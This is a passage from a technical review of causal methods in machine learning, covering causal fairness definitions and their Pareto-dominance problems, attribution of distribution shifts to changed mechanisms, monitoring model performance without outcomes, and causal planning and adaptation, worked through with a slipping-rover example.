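*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022) argues that enforcing causal definitions of fairness can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Its results cover counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness, and definitions based on what each decision would lead to. One definition of this last kind, *counterfactual equalized odds*, requires a college to admit applicants at equal rates across race groups among those who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would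 not.

The argument has three main premises:

- The college can admit only a fixed share of applicants.
- The decision makers agree on how to rank applicants within each race group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. They may disagree about how much diversity matters. For example, each may value an applicant at the probability of graduation, plus a bonus λ ≥ 0 for members of an underrepresented group.
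- These values vary smoothly, without large numbers of applicants tied at the same value.

For counterfactual equalized odds, the proof then runs as follows:

1. If a college admits one applicant and rejects a higher-ranked one from the same group, every decision maker would prefer to swap them. A policy that cannot be improved for everyone must therefore have a single cutoff for each group.
2. Equal admission rates among future graduates mean that one group's cutoff determines the others. The number of places then determines the first cutoff, which leaves at most one candidate policy.
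3. That policy must also give equal admission rates among applicants who would not graduate. With no cutoff left to adjust, it can do so only by coincidence, and a slight change in the distribution of applicants would break the equality.

For almost every distribution, any policy that satisfies the definition is *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning that every decision maker in the class prefers some other feasible policy. Similar arguments apply to counterfactual and path-specific fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove the same result for the ordinary statistical version of equalized odds, so the problem is not unique to causal definitions.

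A simulation of 100,000 college applicants illustrates the theorem. One racial group has fewer educational opportunities, which lowers its members' preparation and test scores, and the college sees only race and test score. For each fairness definition tested, another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class than the policy constrained to satisfy that definition. Counterfactual fairness did especially badly because it forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score.

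The argument that fairness requires this lottery starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance over all the scores the applicant might have had in the other group. None of those scores can give a higher chance, so they must all give the same one. If every score is possible in the counterfactual, everyone in the other group has this chance. The same averaging then shows that everyone in the first group has it too.

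The lottery result does not apply if changing someone's race would change their score by a fixed amount. The college could then use cutoffs that differ by that amount, as the lender's third rule does with cutoffs of 40 and 30. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect it to be rare. The methods of Wang's and Zhang's teams also avoid the lottery, because they assume that each person would have had exactly one state in another group, an assumption that cannot be tested.

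A defender of causal fairness could also challenge the theorem's measure of a better policy. Kusner and colleagues had already argued in 2017 that outcomes such as loan repayment can reflect past discrimination, so a policy that improves them is not necessarily fairer. This argument is only a partial answer in the admissions example, where the preferred policies also admit more students from the disadvantaged group. A stronger reply is that some people object to race influencing a decision, whatever the results. The theorem excludes such people because its decision makers care only about who is admitted. The preferred policies may also need a separate cutoff for each race, which a college barred from considering race could not use.

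Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend including diversity in the objective and choosing the policy with the best expected results. This still requires estimating what each decision would cause and agreeing on how much each result is worth.

### Can anyone intervene on race or sex?

Some statisticians hold that nothing can be a cause unless someone could manipulate it. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider this the greatest difficulty in treating race or gender as a cause, because an analyst has to specify what changing a person's race would involve. It could mean a different name on an application, or a different life from birth. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related objection that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

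Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which might be possible even if making them all together is not. For example, experiments that randomize the names on job applications intervene on the race that an employer perceives.

Such experiments test only the direct route. If a researcher changed the group on the lender's application form to A, the income and neighbourhood on the form would stay the same. The first two rules would pass, including the one that penalizes the neighbourhood, and the third would fail, even though it is the only one that is counterfactually fair. To test counterfactual fairness, the researcher would need to know what the applicant would have earned if they had lived as a member of group A, and no experiment on application forms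 can show that.

### Conflicts with accuracy, robustness and privacy

Fairness is one of several demands on a model that can conflict. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that such conflicts arise because each demand requires the model's behaviour to stay the same under different changes:

- Fairness requires it to stay the same when a protected attribute changes.
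- Robustness requires it to stay the same when the model moves to a new environment.
- Privacy requires it to stay the same when one person's data enters or leaves the training set.

Using any pattern that helps prediction improves a model's accuracy. Binkyte and colleagues argue that the conflicts between accuracy and fairness become worse when designers suppress every pattern linked to a sensitive variable. A causal graph lets designers block only the harmful paths from that variable.

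A simulation of 6,000 hospital patients illustrates this. The model predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Age group affects readmission through laboratory results, which the example treats as legitimate, and through the type of insurance, which it treats as unfair. The hospital affects readmission through its policies. It also leaves marks on medical images, but these marks do not affect readmission.

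Adding noise to every feature for privacy reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance type. Penalizing differences between age groups made predictions fairer but suppressed useful laboratory information. The causal model, which used only the laboratory results and the hospital, did best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with partial causal knowledge, trained on data from several simulated hospitals, did best at a new hospital.

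The experiment's design explains much of the causal model's success. The fairness score measures how much predictions depend on the type of insurance, which is not an input to the causal model. The explainability score measures how much predictions depend on the approved features, so the causal model automatically gets a perfect score, as Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. Its advantage in accuracy must come from including the hospital, because the unrestricted model had all its other inputs and more. Binkyte and colleagues respond that the causal graph justifies including the hospital, but a purely statistical model could have used it too. They also tested only one causal model, with one set of numbers.

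A causal graph can resolve a conflict when the harmful and useful influences travel along different arrows. Ignoring the marks on the images makes the model more robust, and the model loses no accuracy if it has data on the hospital and the other causes. Insurance type, however, does affect readmission in the simulation. Ignoring it will make a model less accurate than one that has the same information plus insurance type, so the graph shows where fairness and accuracy conflict but does not resolve the conflict. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some such conflicts will remain and that people will have to settle them by deciding what they value. The lender faces the same choice about income. The graph shows that the dispute is about the arrow from group to income, but it does not show whether a loan decision should depend on that arrow.

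## Finding which mechanism changed when performance drops

A limit on slips, harm or unfairness is reliable only while the mechanisms behind the calculation stay the same. Suppose the rover's operator sets a limit of 10% and approves "fast only on dry floors", under which the rover slips on 6% of trips. Some months later, the rate is 12.5%. An alarm on the slip rate would detect the increase but would not show whether to mend the roof, replace the tyres or have the rover plan a new policy.

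*Detection* means finding that two samples, such as the trips from two months, come from different distributions. *Attribution* means finding which mechanisms changed and how much of the performance drop each accounts for. In this case, two mechanisms changed. Wet floors rose from 20% to 50% of trips, and worn tyres raised the slip rate for fast driving on dry floors from 5% to 15%. Slow driving on wet floors still ends in a slip 10% of the time.

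The easiest change to detect may not be the one that matters. With 100 trips from each period, the rise in wet floors would be 4.7 times its standard error, while the rise in slips on dry floors would be only 1.8 times. An operator who investigated the clearest signal would therefore start with the weather.

### Swapping old mechanisms for new ones

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, introduced a method for attributing such a change to mechanisms. It has four steps:

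1. *Factor the distribution.* Write the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms. For the rover, this is P(floor) × P(speed | floor) × P(slip | floor, speed).
2. *Estimate each mechanism twice*, from the old data and from the new.
3. *Swap.* For every set T of mechanisms, use the new version of those in T and the old version of the rest, and compute the resulting slip rate, v(T).
4. *Divide the change.* Average each mechanism's effect over all orders of swapping, as in the earlier division of responsibility among agents. With n mechanisms, the Shapley value of mechanism j is

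   φ_j = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with j added) − v(T) ],

   where the sum runs over all sets T that do not contain j.

The rover's policy has not changed, so swapping it makes no difference and its value is 0. That leaves four combinations:

| Floors | Tyres | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old (20% wet) | Old | 6% |
| New (50% wet) | Old | 7.5% |
| Old (20% wet) | Worn | 14% |
| New (50% wet) | Worn | 12.5% |

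If the weather changes first, it adds 1.5 points and the tyres then add 5. If the tyres change first, they add 8 points and the weather then removes 1.5. Averaging each contribution over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0 for the weather and 6.5 points for the tyres, which sum to the whole rise from 6% to 12.5%.

The weather's value is zero because two real effects cancel. With good tyres, the rover slips more often on wet floors (10%) than on dry ones (5%), so more rain means more slips. With worn tyres, it slips less often on wet floors (10%) than on dry ones (15%) because it slows down on wet floors, so more rain means fewer slips.

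The Shapley values also do not give the effect of a repair. New tyres would lower the current slip rate from 12.5% to 7.5%, a reduction of 5 points, although the Shapley value for the tyres is 6.5. Drying the floors without replacing the tyres would raise the slip rate to 14%. An operator choosing a repair should therefore look at the slip rates for all four combinations of tyres and floors as well as the Shapley values.

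The answer also depends on the quantity being explained. Budhathoki and colleagues also attribute changes in the whole joint distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is a sum of one term for each mechanism, so they don't need to average over orders. By this measure, the weather accounts for 86% of the change in the rover's data, although its Shapley value for slips is zero.

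Sampling noise can give an unchanged mechanism a non-zero value. To guard against this, Budhathoki and colleagues pool the two samples, label each row "old" or "new", and test whether a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of that label. If the test finds no dependence, they treat the mechanism as unchanged and set its value to zero. The test can miss a real change when data are scarce. With 100 trips from each period, a test at the usual 5% level would miss the worn tyres slightly more than half the time.

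They also applied the method to US census records from 1994, to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000 a year. Almost all of the difference came from the mechanism for occupation given education. The graph had only three variables (education, occupation and income), so the effect of any omitted influence on occupation, such as caring for children, would also be counted as part of this mechanism.

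### Should the order of changes matter?

In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2021 method, object to averaging over all orders. They argue that when the graph puts the causes in a single order, the Shapley value includes orders that are causally impossible. They instead change causes before effects, and credit each mechanism with what it adds once its causes have their new values. For the rover, this attributes 1.5 points to the weather and 5 to the tyres.

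The 5 points match what new tyres would save now, so this version is more useful for planning repairs. The claim that other orders are impossible is less convincing. On each trip, the floor is wet or dry before the rover slips, but the tyres can still wear out months before the rain. Zhou and colleagues' simulations are also weak evidence for the claim. Their method was more accurate when two mechanisms changed, but the simulations measured accuracy against the ordered contribution.

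The new method's practical advantages are clearer. For a graph of 34 business measures and a year of daily data, the 2021 method took minutes to run, and over ten minutes with confidence intervals. Its monthly comparisons, with about 30 daily figures each, were too noisy to use. The new method handles over 130 measures in 1.6 seconds because it uses exact formulas, such as revenue = units sold × average price, for most of the system. It needs causal arrows only for influences the formulas omit, such as the effect of price on units sold.

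### Attributing a drop in a model's performance

A small shift can reduce a model's accuracy more than a large one. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) therefore applies the same swapping procedure to a model's average loss. A mechanism's value is negative if its change reduced the loss.

Nobody has data from a world in which only some of the mechanisms changed, so Zhang and colleagues reweight the old data to imitate one. Each old case receives a weight equal to the product, over the swapped mechanisms, of

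P_new(variable | its causes) / P_old(variable | its causes).

The method estimates the rover's slip rate in the new weather with the old tyres by reweighting the old trips. Each trip on a wet floor counts 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times, and each trip on a dry floor counts 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times. The weighted slip rate is 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.05 = 7.5%, as in the table. When variables have many possible values, the method estimates the ratios by training classifiers to tell old cases from new ones.

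This requires a known causal graph, records of every variable in it, and outcomes from both periods. The old data must also cover the conditions in the new data. If floors became icy and the old logs contained no trips on icy floors, no weighting of old trips could reproduce the change. If the old logs contained only a few such trips, those trips would get very large weights and the estimate would be very noisy.

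In one case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using data from hospitals in the Midwestern United States, after removing some older patients to create a known shift. They then tested it in the South, with data from only 250 patients. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 worse in the South, and the method attributed 29.5% of this drop to age. Training on additional older Midwestern patients reduced the drop by 36.6%. This approach also worked better than retraining on the few southern patients, alone or combined with the original data.

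This is good evidence that the method can find a shift and point to a useful remedy, but weaker evidence for the rest of the attribution, because the researchers had created only the age shift and did not know how much the others truly contributed. In a second study, on tumour images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the losses in accuracy to differences between the images rather than to how pathologists labelled them. The true contributions were again unknown, but the result fits earlier work, which found that methods for adapting to new images help on this dataset.

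### When the graph is wrong

The same drop in performance can have different explanations under different causal graphs. If a model predicts Y from X, a change in the distribution of X may explain the whole drop when X causes Y, but a change in Y may explain an identical drop when Y causes X. Zhang and colleagues tested a simulated case in which only the mechanism producing Y from X had changed. Their method attributed none of the drop to X when given the correct graph, but attributed part of it to each mechanism when the arrow was reversed.

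A missing variable can be just as misleading. If nobody recorded the floor, an engineer would see in the rover's logs only that slow trips had risen from 20% to 50% of the total. Using a graph without the floor, the engineer would attribute this rise to the mechanism for speed and might look for a fault in a policy that had not changed. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that data determine the Shapley values only if they also determine the graph.

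### Tracing a change through software

Many changes start in the software that prepares an agent's data. More trips may have "wet" recorded because it rained, because someone smudged the camera lens or because an update changed the program that interprets the image. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose drawing the software and its surroundings as connected causal graphs. In their example, a company predicts which customers are likely to leave and ranks promotions to offer them. When the rankings shift, an investigator works through up to three views:

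1. *The whole system.* This graph contains only the main outputs, such as customer features, predictions and decisions. Attribution shows which team's part of the system to examine.
2. *One subsystem.* This graph adds the intermediate steps and the conditions that affect them, such as the model version, parsing errors and the age of the data. If most of the change traces to parsing errors, the search ends there.
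3. *The environment.* If the raw data had already shifted when they entered the system, the investigator considers outside causes, such as a service outage or a different mix of customers.

Ruling out software faults before attributing a drop in performance to the outside world is sensible, because the two can produce identical data. The maps may still not identify the cause, since several variables may have contributed and an unrecorded outside cause looks the same as an undiscovered fault. The paper presents a design and a research agenda but does not evaluate the approach on a working system.

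### Monitoring without outcomes

Attributing a performance drop to a changed mechanism requires outcomes, which may arrive late. A bank may learn only months after making a loan whether the borrower will default. In the meantime, operators often monitor the model's inputs. For the rover, this would reveal the rain but not the worn tyres, which change the slip rate without changing the recorded floor and speed.

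Estimating performance without outcomes is impossible if any kind of shift can occur, so every method has to assume something about the shift. One approach reweights old cases to match the new inputs, and assumes that outcomes still depend on inputs in the same way. Another pairs each new case with a similar old one and assumes that both have the same outcome. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) matches cases in this second way using optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability. It then uses Shapley values to divide the estimated loss among the input features.

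Decker and colleagues prove that if the shift changes outcome probabilities by at most ε, the estimated average loss is off by at most 2ε, on a scale where the maximum loss is 1. In tests on images with simulated camera faults, their scores correlated at 0.25 to 0.82 with the actual effect of undoing the shift in parts of the image. The correlations for two simpler methods never exceeded 0.32. These tests satisfied the method's main assumption because camera faults do not change what is in front of the camera.

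They object that causal attribution needs complete knowledge of how the data arise, which they consider infeasible in practice. Their own method doesn't need a causal graph, but it attributes the drop to features rather than mechanisms. If rain caused both wetter floors and darker images, the method could attribute part of the drop to each without identifying rain as the cause.

In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) proposes raising an alarm when the features' contributions to a model's predictions differ between the training data and new data. This can be more sensitive than monitoring the inputs alone, but Decker and colleagues point out that it is unclear when such a change reliably indicates worse performance.

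### Separating faults from real change

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a method assumes the wrong kind of shift. The researchers study a model that predicts which users will leave a music service. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a program fails to match users with their listening records and fills in zeros, which does not affect whether they leave.

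The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| What changed | Assume performance is unchanged | Reweight old cases | Match old and new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

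When both changed, assuming that nothing had happened was better than either method. Leest and colleagues' own approach reproduces both changes on old data with known outcomes:

1. *Reproduce the faults.* If 30% of records now fail to match, blank out the same share of the old records and process them as the live system would.
2. *Reproduce the population.* Reweight the old cases to match the new ones, using only variables that the faults do not affect.
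3. *Score the model* on the altered cases to estimate its current performance.
4. *Undo one fault* and score the model again. The difference estimates the gain from repairing that fault.

Suppose the rover has good tyres, half of all floors are wet, and its sensor reports half of the wet floors as dry. Only 25% of floors then appear wet, close to the usual 20%, so a monitor could easily miss the problem. But the rover drives fast on the wet floors it fails to detect, and slips on 17.5% of trips. Repairing the sensor would lower this to 7.5%, a drop of 10 points. A test that assumed the old weather would predict a drop of only 4 points, from 10% to 6%.

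Accounting for both kinds of change usually gave the best estimates in experiments on 15 datasets with simulated faults. For the music service with missing data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. Including the population change improved estimates of the gain from repairs in every combination of dataset, fault type and measure that the paper reports. However, in most of the experiments the method was given the faults as input, and an operator would have to discover them.

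The researchers tested the approach in a twelve-week simulation with five introduced faults, where outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a failure affected many user profiles, but fixing it would have helped little. The most useful repair would have been to an error in payment types. In week 8, the method missed a sharp drop in performance. The share of users who left had nearly doubled since the previous week, and none of the reproduced changes explained the increase.

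Leest and colleagues score a prediction on old data against the recorded outcome, which is valid if the prediction does not influence the outcome. But a rover's choice of speed affects whether it slips. If the operator reproduced the sensor fault on old trips, the rover would drive fast on some wet floors where it had originally driven slowly, and the recorded outcomes for those trips would be for the wrong speed. The operator would need to get the 50% slip rate from another source, such as the human drivers' logs.

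### When the agent's actions change the data

An agent's caution can also make a danger look smaller than it is, as the human drivers' caution did in their logs. The rover with worn tyres slips less often on wet floors than on dry ones, but if an operator therefore allowed it to drive fast on wet floors, it would slip on at least half of those trips. If the rover learned to avoid wet corridors altogether, it would record fewer wet floors, and an operator could wrongly conclude that the building was drying out.

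Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study this problem in a hospital. A model predicts which patients will return within 30 days, and clinicians can arrange follow-up appointments for those at high risk. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients would return without follow-up, and follow-up prevents half of these returns. If all 100 receive follow-up, only 20 return, and the model appears to have become less accurate because clinicians used its predictions to prevent the other 20 returns.

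A causal monitor instead estimates how accurate the predictions would be if every patient received the same treatment. The data can come from randomizing treatment, or from ordinary records that meet the conditions for back-door adjustment. Feng and colleagues list other ways a model can affect its own monitoring data. For example, clinicians may consult the model only for difficult cases, or patients who distrust the model may leave the hospital.

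They also compare three standards for raising an alarm. The simplest raises an alarm when average accuracy falls below a threshold. It is easy to interpret but can miss a decline in one group of patients. Checking each group separately can reveal such a decline but requires more data and more tests. The strictest requires that predicted risks not be too extreme for any kind of patient. It can detect problems sooner, but an alarm may concern a tiny group or a fault the model had from the start.

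More tests also mean more false alarms. An operator who tests 20 unchanged mechanisms every day at the 5% level should expect, on average, one false alarm a day. A monitor that runs continuously should therefore limit the chance of a false alarm over its whole period of use. A stricter limit delays real alarms, and this delay matters more when each day of faulty operation could injure someone.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method for detecting whether a model or some outside factor caused a shift in a stream of data. Randomization offers a more direct check on whether a model's outputs affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning one of two predictions to each case at random, before anyone deploys a model, and comparing the outcomes. If the outcome rates are α₀ and α₁, they estimate the minimum number of cases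 per group as

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

for a test at the 5% level. For the rover's original slip rates of 14% at the fast speed and 2.8% at the slow one, this is 48 trips at each speed. That is only enough to detect the difference about half the time, and an 80% chance would take roughly twice as many. To distinguish 14% from 13%, the formula gives about 9,000 trips at each speed.

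The comparison also assumes that the effect is similar for everyone. If a prediction helped half the people and harmed the other half equally, the average outcomes would match and the test would detect no effect. Random assignment may also be unacceptable when the prediction determines whether a patient receives curative treatment or only palliative care.

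## Planning and adapting after a shift

An operator with enough logged trips can trace a drop in performance to worn tyres, but the rover still has to decide how to drive. On a dry floor with good tyres, driving fast is worth 0.6 units more than driving slowly. Worn tyres raise the rover's chance of slipping on a fast trip from 5% to 15%, and driving fast is then worth 0.4 units less than driving slowly.

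Only one of the rover's four slip rates has changed, so the rover needs to relearn only that one. Measuring it with 100 fast trips on dry floors would cause about 15 slips. If the rover instead discarded its whole model and made 100 trips for each combination of speed and floor, it would slip about 76 times. Fifty of those slips would come from driving fast on wet floors, where the slip rate had not changed.

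This saving depends on the hypothesis that small shifts usually alter only a few mechanisms. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* calls this hypothesis *sparse mechanism shift*, and it applies to causal mechanisms in particular. The table gives two descriptions of a rover that drives fast only on dry floors, the first from cause to effect and the second from effect to cause.

| | Original | Wetter floors | Worn tyres |
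|---|---|---|---|
| *Cause to effect* | | | |
| Wet floors | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Slips on wet floors | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Slips on dry floors | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| *Effect to cause* | | | |
| Slips | 6% | 7.5% | 14% |
| Wet floors among trips with a slip | 33% | 67% | 14% |
| Wet floors among trips without a slip | 19% | 49% | 21% |

The two descriptions fit the data equally well, but each shift changes one number in the first and all three in the second. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls this a main argument for the efficiency of causal models, because the whole of a non-causal model would need fine-tuning.

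### Are real shifts sparse?

Much of the research that uses the hypothesis does not test it. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) finds the causal graph by counting, for each candidate graph, how many conditional distributions change between each pair of environments. For the rover, each shift in the table changes one distribution if the arrow runs from floor to slip and two if it runs from slip to floor. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds the hypothesis into a prior that gives each mechanism a small chance of changing.

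In *Evolving Causal Regulatory Networks (ECR-Net)*, Binish, Ahadh and colleagues (2026) penalize differences between the graphs for successive periods. Their method recovered graphs better than one that assumed a single fixed graph. But in their simulations, each graph differed from the last by only small edits, such as one arrow removed and one added, and the method was given the times of the changes. The results therefore show that the penalty helps when shifts are sparse, but they don't show whether real shifts are sparse.

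A sparse shift can also look dense when a variable is missing. Suppose people are driving the rover again, nobody records the floor, and the share of wet floors rises from 20% to 50%. The share of fast trips falls from 74% to 50%, the slip rate for fast trips rises from 6.2% to 9.5%, and the rate for slow trips rises from 7.2% to 9.1%. The mechanisms for speed and slipping both seem to have changed, though only the weather did. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) treats two mechanisms repeatedly shifting together as a clue that a hidden common cause may be responsible.

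### Does the causal model adapt faster?

Having fewer mechanisms to update does not guarantee faster learning. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, compared two models of a cause and an effect, each with K possible values. The causal model stores the distribution of the cause and that of the effect given the cause. The anticausal model stores the reverse. Both start with a perfect fit, and after an intervention they adjust their parameters slightly with each new example. How fast they adapt depends mainly on

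δ = ‖θ⁽⁰⁾ − θ*‖²,

the squared distance between the old parameters and the nearest ones that fit the new data.

If the intervention changes the cause, δ is at least K times as large for the anticausal model. If it instead gives the effect a new distribution that does not depend on the cause, the causal model must change all K of its conditional distributions, and the anticausal model can start closer to its target. In simulations with K = 20, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause. After changes to the effect, the anticausal model adapted faster under one way of generating the data, and neither model was consistently faster under the other way. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a protected attribute and also finds that the anticausal model can adapt faster when the change is large enough.

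Worn tyres change the mechanism of an effect, so the factor of K does not apply to them. A correct graph does not supply the new mechanism either. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found that a model's accuracy in recovering the graph did not predict its accuracy on counterfactual questions. When the rule for the next state had changed, even a correct graph did not help. A graph helped reliably only when some information was missing, the training data contained a moderate amount of intervention, and each variable kept its meaning after the shift.

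### A joint belief about the state and the shift

The rover does not know at first that its tyres are worn. Ceriscioli and Mohan deal with unknown shifts by having the agent infer the shift along with the state. Their causal POMDP works as follows:

1. *Separate the mechanisms.* Write the probability of the next state as a product with one factor, T_i, for each state variable given its direct causes.
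2. *List the possible shifts.* Each shift σ is an intervention with a matrix of probabilities p_ij, whose rows each sum to 1. It changes the distribution of a variable X to

   P(X = x_j | causes; σ) = Σ_i p_ij P(X = x_i | causes),

   so p_ij is the chance that the shift turns the value x_i into x_j.
3. *Set a joint belief.* Give every combination of state s and shift σ a probability b(s, σ). Without prior knowledge, all can be equal.
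4. *Update it.* After action a and observation o′, the new belief is

   b′(s′, σ) = [O(s′, o′) / P(o′ | a, b)] × Σ_s b(s, σ) Π_i T_i(v_i′ | a, causes; σ),

   where v_i′ is the value of variable i in the new state s′. O is 1 if the observation is compatible with s′ and 0 otherwise, and dividing by P(o′ | a, b) makes the probabilities sum to 1.
5. *Plan.* Choose the action with the highest expected long-term reward under the joint belief.

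For the worn tyres, the matrix turns 10.5% of slip-free trips into slips, which raises the slip rate from 5% to 15% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.105 = 0.15). It must apply only to fast driving on dry floors, because it would also raise the slip rate for slow driving on wet floors from 10% to 19.5%, although that rate has not changed. A shift that depends on conditions therefore needs a separate matrix for each condition.

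Suppose the rover starts with even odds on good and worn tyres, drives fast on a dry floor and slips. The probability that the tyres are worn rises to

0.5 × 0.15 / (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.75.

A second such slip raises it to 0.9. A trip without a slip is much weaker evidence, and about ten of them cancel out one slip.

The belief has to be joint because either the state or the shift can explain the same observation. Suppose a blurry camera leaves the rover only 90% sure that the floor is dry, and suppose worn tyres make no difference on wet floors.

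| Tyres | Floor | Belief before | Chance of a slip at the fast speed | Belief after a slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Dry | 45% | 5% | 16% |
| Good | Wet | 5% | 50% | 18% |
| Worn | Dry | 45% | 15% | 48% |
| Worn | Wet | 5% | 50% | 18% |

The probability of worn tyres now rises only to 66%, because the floor may have been wet. The probability of a wet floor rises from 10% to 36%. If the rover later confirms that the floor was dry, the probability of worn tyres rises to 75%, as before.

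### Why ordinary planners still apply

In any POMDP, the expected reward of a fixed plan is an average over what might be true, weighted by the agent's belief. It is therefore a linear function of the belief. At each belief, the agent picks the plan with the highest value, so the overall value function consists of flat pieces and is convex. Many planning algorithms depend on this shape, because they can store the function as a list of coefficients called α-vectors. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the shape survives an unknown shift when the agent plans a finite number of steps ahead:

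V(b) = max_i Σ_s ∫ α_i(s, σ) b(s, σ) dσ.

Suppose the rover plans one trip over a dry floor and assigns probability p to its tyres being worn. Driving fast is worth 0.5 − p and driving slowly is worth −0.1. The value function is the higher of these two lines, which cross at p = 0.6. At p = 0.5 the rover drives fast, but one slip raises p above 0.6, so it slows down.

If the list of shifts is finite, one can treat the shift as a hidden state variable that never changes, and the theorem follows from the standard result for POMDPs. The proof also covers continuous ranges of shifts, but each α is then a function over the whole range, so an existing planner would generally need an approximation.

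The shape also does not make planning fast. Ten mechanisms that could each change in three ways give over a million combinations of shifts, but only 436 if at most two change at once, so the sparse-shift hypothesis can help here too.

The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments. Someone must specify the candidate shifts, and an agent cannot identify a cause that is not among them. If the rover considers only good and worn tyres, and cleaners start using a slippery polish, the rover will become nearly certain after a run of slips that its tyres are worn. Slowing down on dry floors would still be sensible, but replacing the tyres would not help.

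Different shifts can also produce the same data. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, a fair coin starts to land heads three-quarters of the time. One possible shift turns half of the tails into heads. Another turns every tail into a head and half of the heads into tails. Both have the same effect on this coin's odds, so no number of tosses could distinguish them. But if someone swapped in a coin that would always land heads without a shift, it would land heads every time under the first shift and only half the time under the second.

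### Repairing only the mechanisms that cause surprises

An agent can also search for the change one mechanism at a time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, present a system called Causal Core, which stores each mechanism as a separate entry with an action, the context in which it works, the variable it affects, the resulting value and the delay. After a shift, the system repairs the entries selectively:

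1. Test each entry several times and record how often the result is a surprise.
2. Select the entries whose surprise rate is above a threshold.
3. Retest those entries and replace each with the candidate that best fits the new results.
4. Leave all the other entries as they were.

If unchanged entries produce surprises at a rate of at most q and changed ones at a rate of at least p, then

m ≥ 2 ln(n/δ) / (p − q)²

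tests per entry are enough to find exactly the changed ones among n entries with probability 1 − δ. With ten entries, 95% confidence and surprise rates of 10% and 90%, 17 tests of each are enough. With rates of 5% and 15%, as for slips before and after the tyre wear, the formula gives 1,060. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the dependence on the square of the gap is unavoidable in general. Selective repair is therefore cheap for a reversed motor and expensive for a slightly worn tyre.

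Using surprises to choose which mechanisms to retest is still much better than guessing. If two of ten mechanisms have changed, retesting five at random will include both only 22% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with TD-MPC2, a pretrained world model for simulated robots. They reversed the effect of one actuator and measured whether decoders attached to the model could predict the direction of each actuator's effect.

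| Method | Correct direction for the reversed actuator | Error on unchanged responses |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 5.7% | 0.673 |
| Update the whole decoder | 69.4% | 1.460 |
| Selective repair | 94.8% | 0.673 |

Selective repair found the reversed actuator in all nine runs after testing each actuator in only five states. The general update corrected part of the fault but worsened predictions that had been accurate. However, selective repair had an advantage that the general update lacked, because it only had to choose between "normal" and "reversed" for each actuator, and one of the two was always correct. The comparison also measured predictions, not whether the robots completed their tasks.

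An agent can repair entries selectively only if it has stored the right mechanisms. In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a world model predicted the next observation with 90.5% accuracy but scored only 0.24 out of 1 at identifying which variable each action directly affected. One source of error is a variable that copies another. If a warning light comes on whenever the rover slips, an agent may record that driving fast turns on the light and miss the slip. In a test with an older language model, Qwen2.5-7B, a rule that compared outcomes with and without an action found every changed delay but also accepted 94.4% of the copies. Adding a check for copies cut that share to 5.6%, and the rule still found every changed delay.

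### Remembering more than one causal graph

Some apparent shifts are conditions that come and go. In the earlier locked-door example, an agent that deletes the arrow from "push" to "open" must relearn it when someone unlocks the door. Zhao and colleagues instead keep several causal graphs in a *meta-causal graph*, with a rule for when each applies. A neural network converts the current state into a list of numbers and matches that list to the nearest of several learned codes. Each code has its own table of arrow probabilities, so the agent switches graphs when the code changes, and nobody has to label the conditions.

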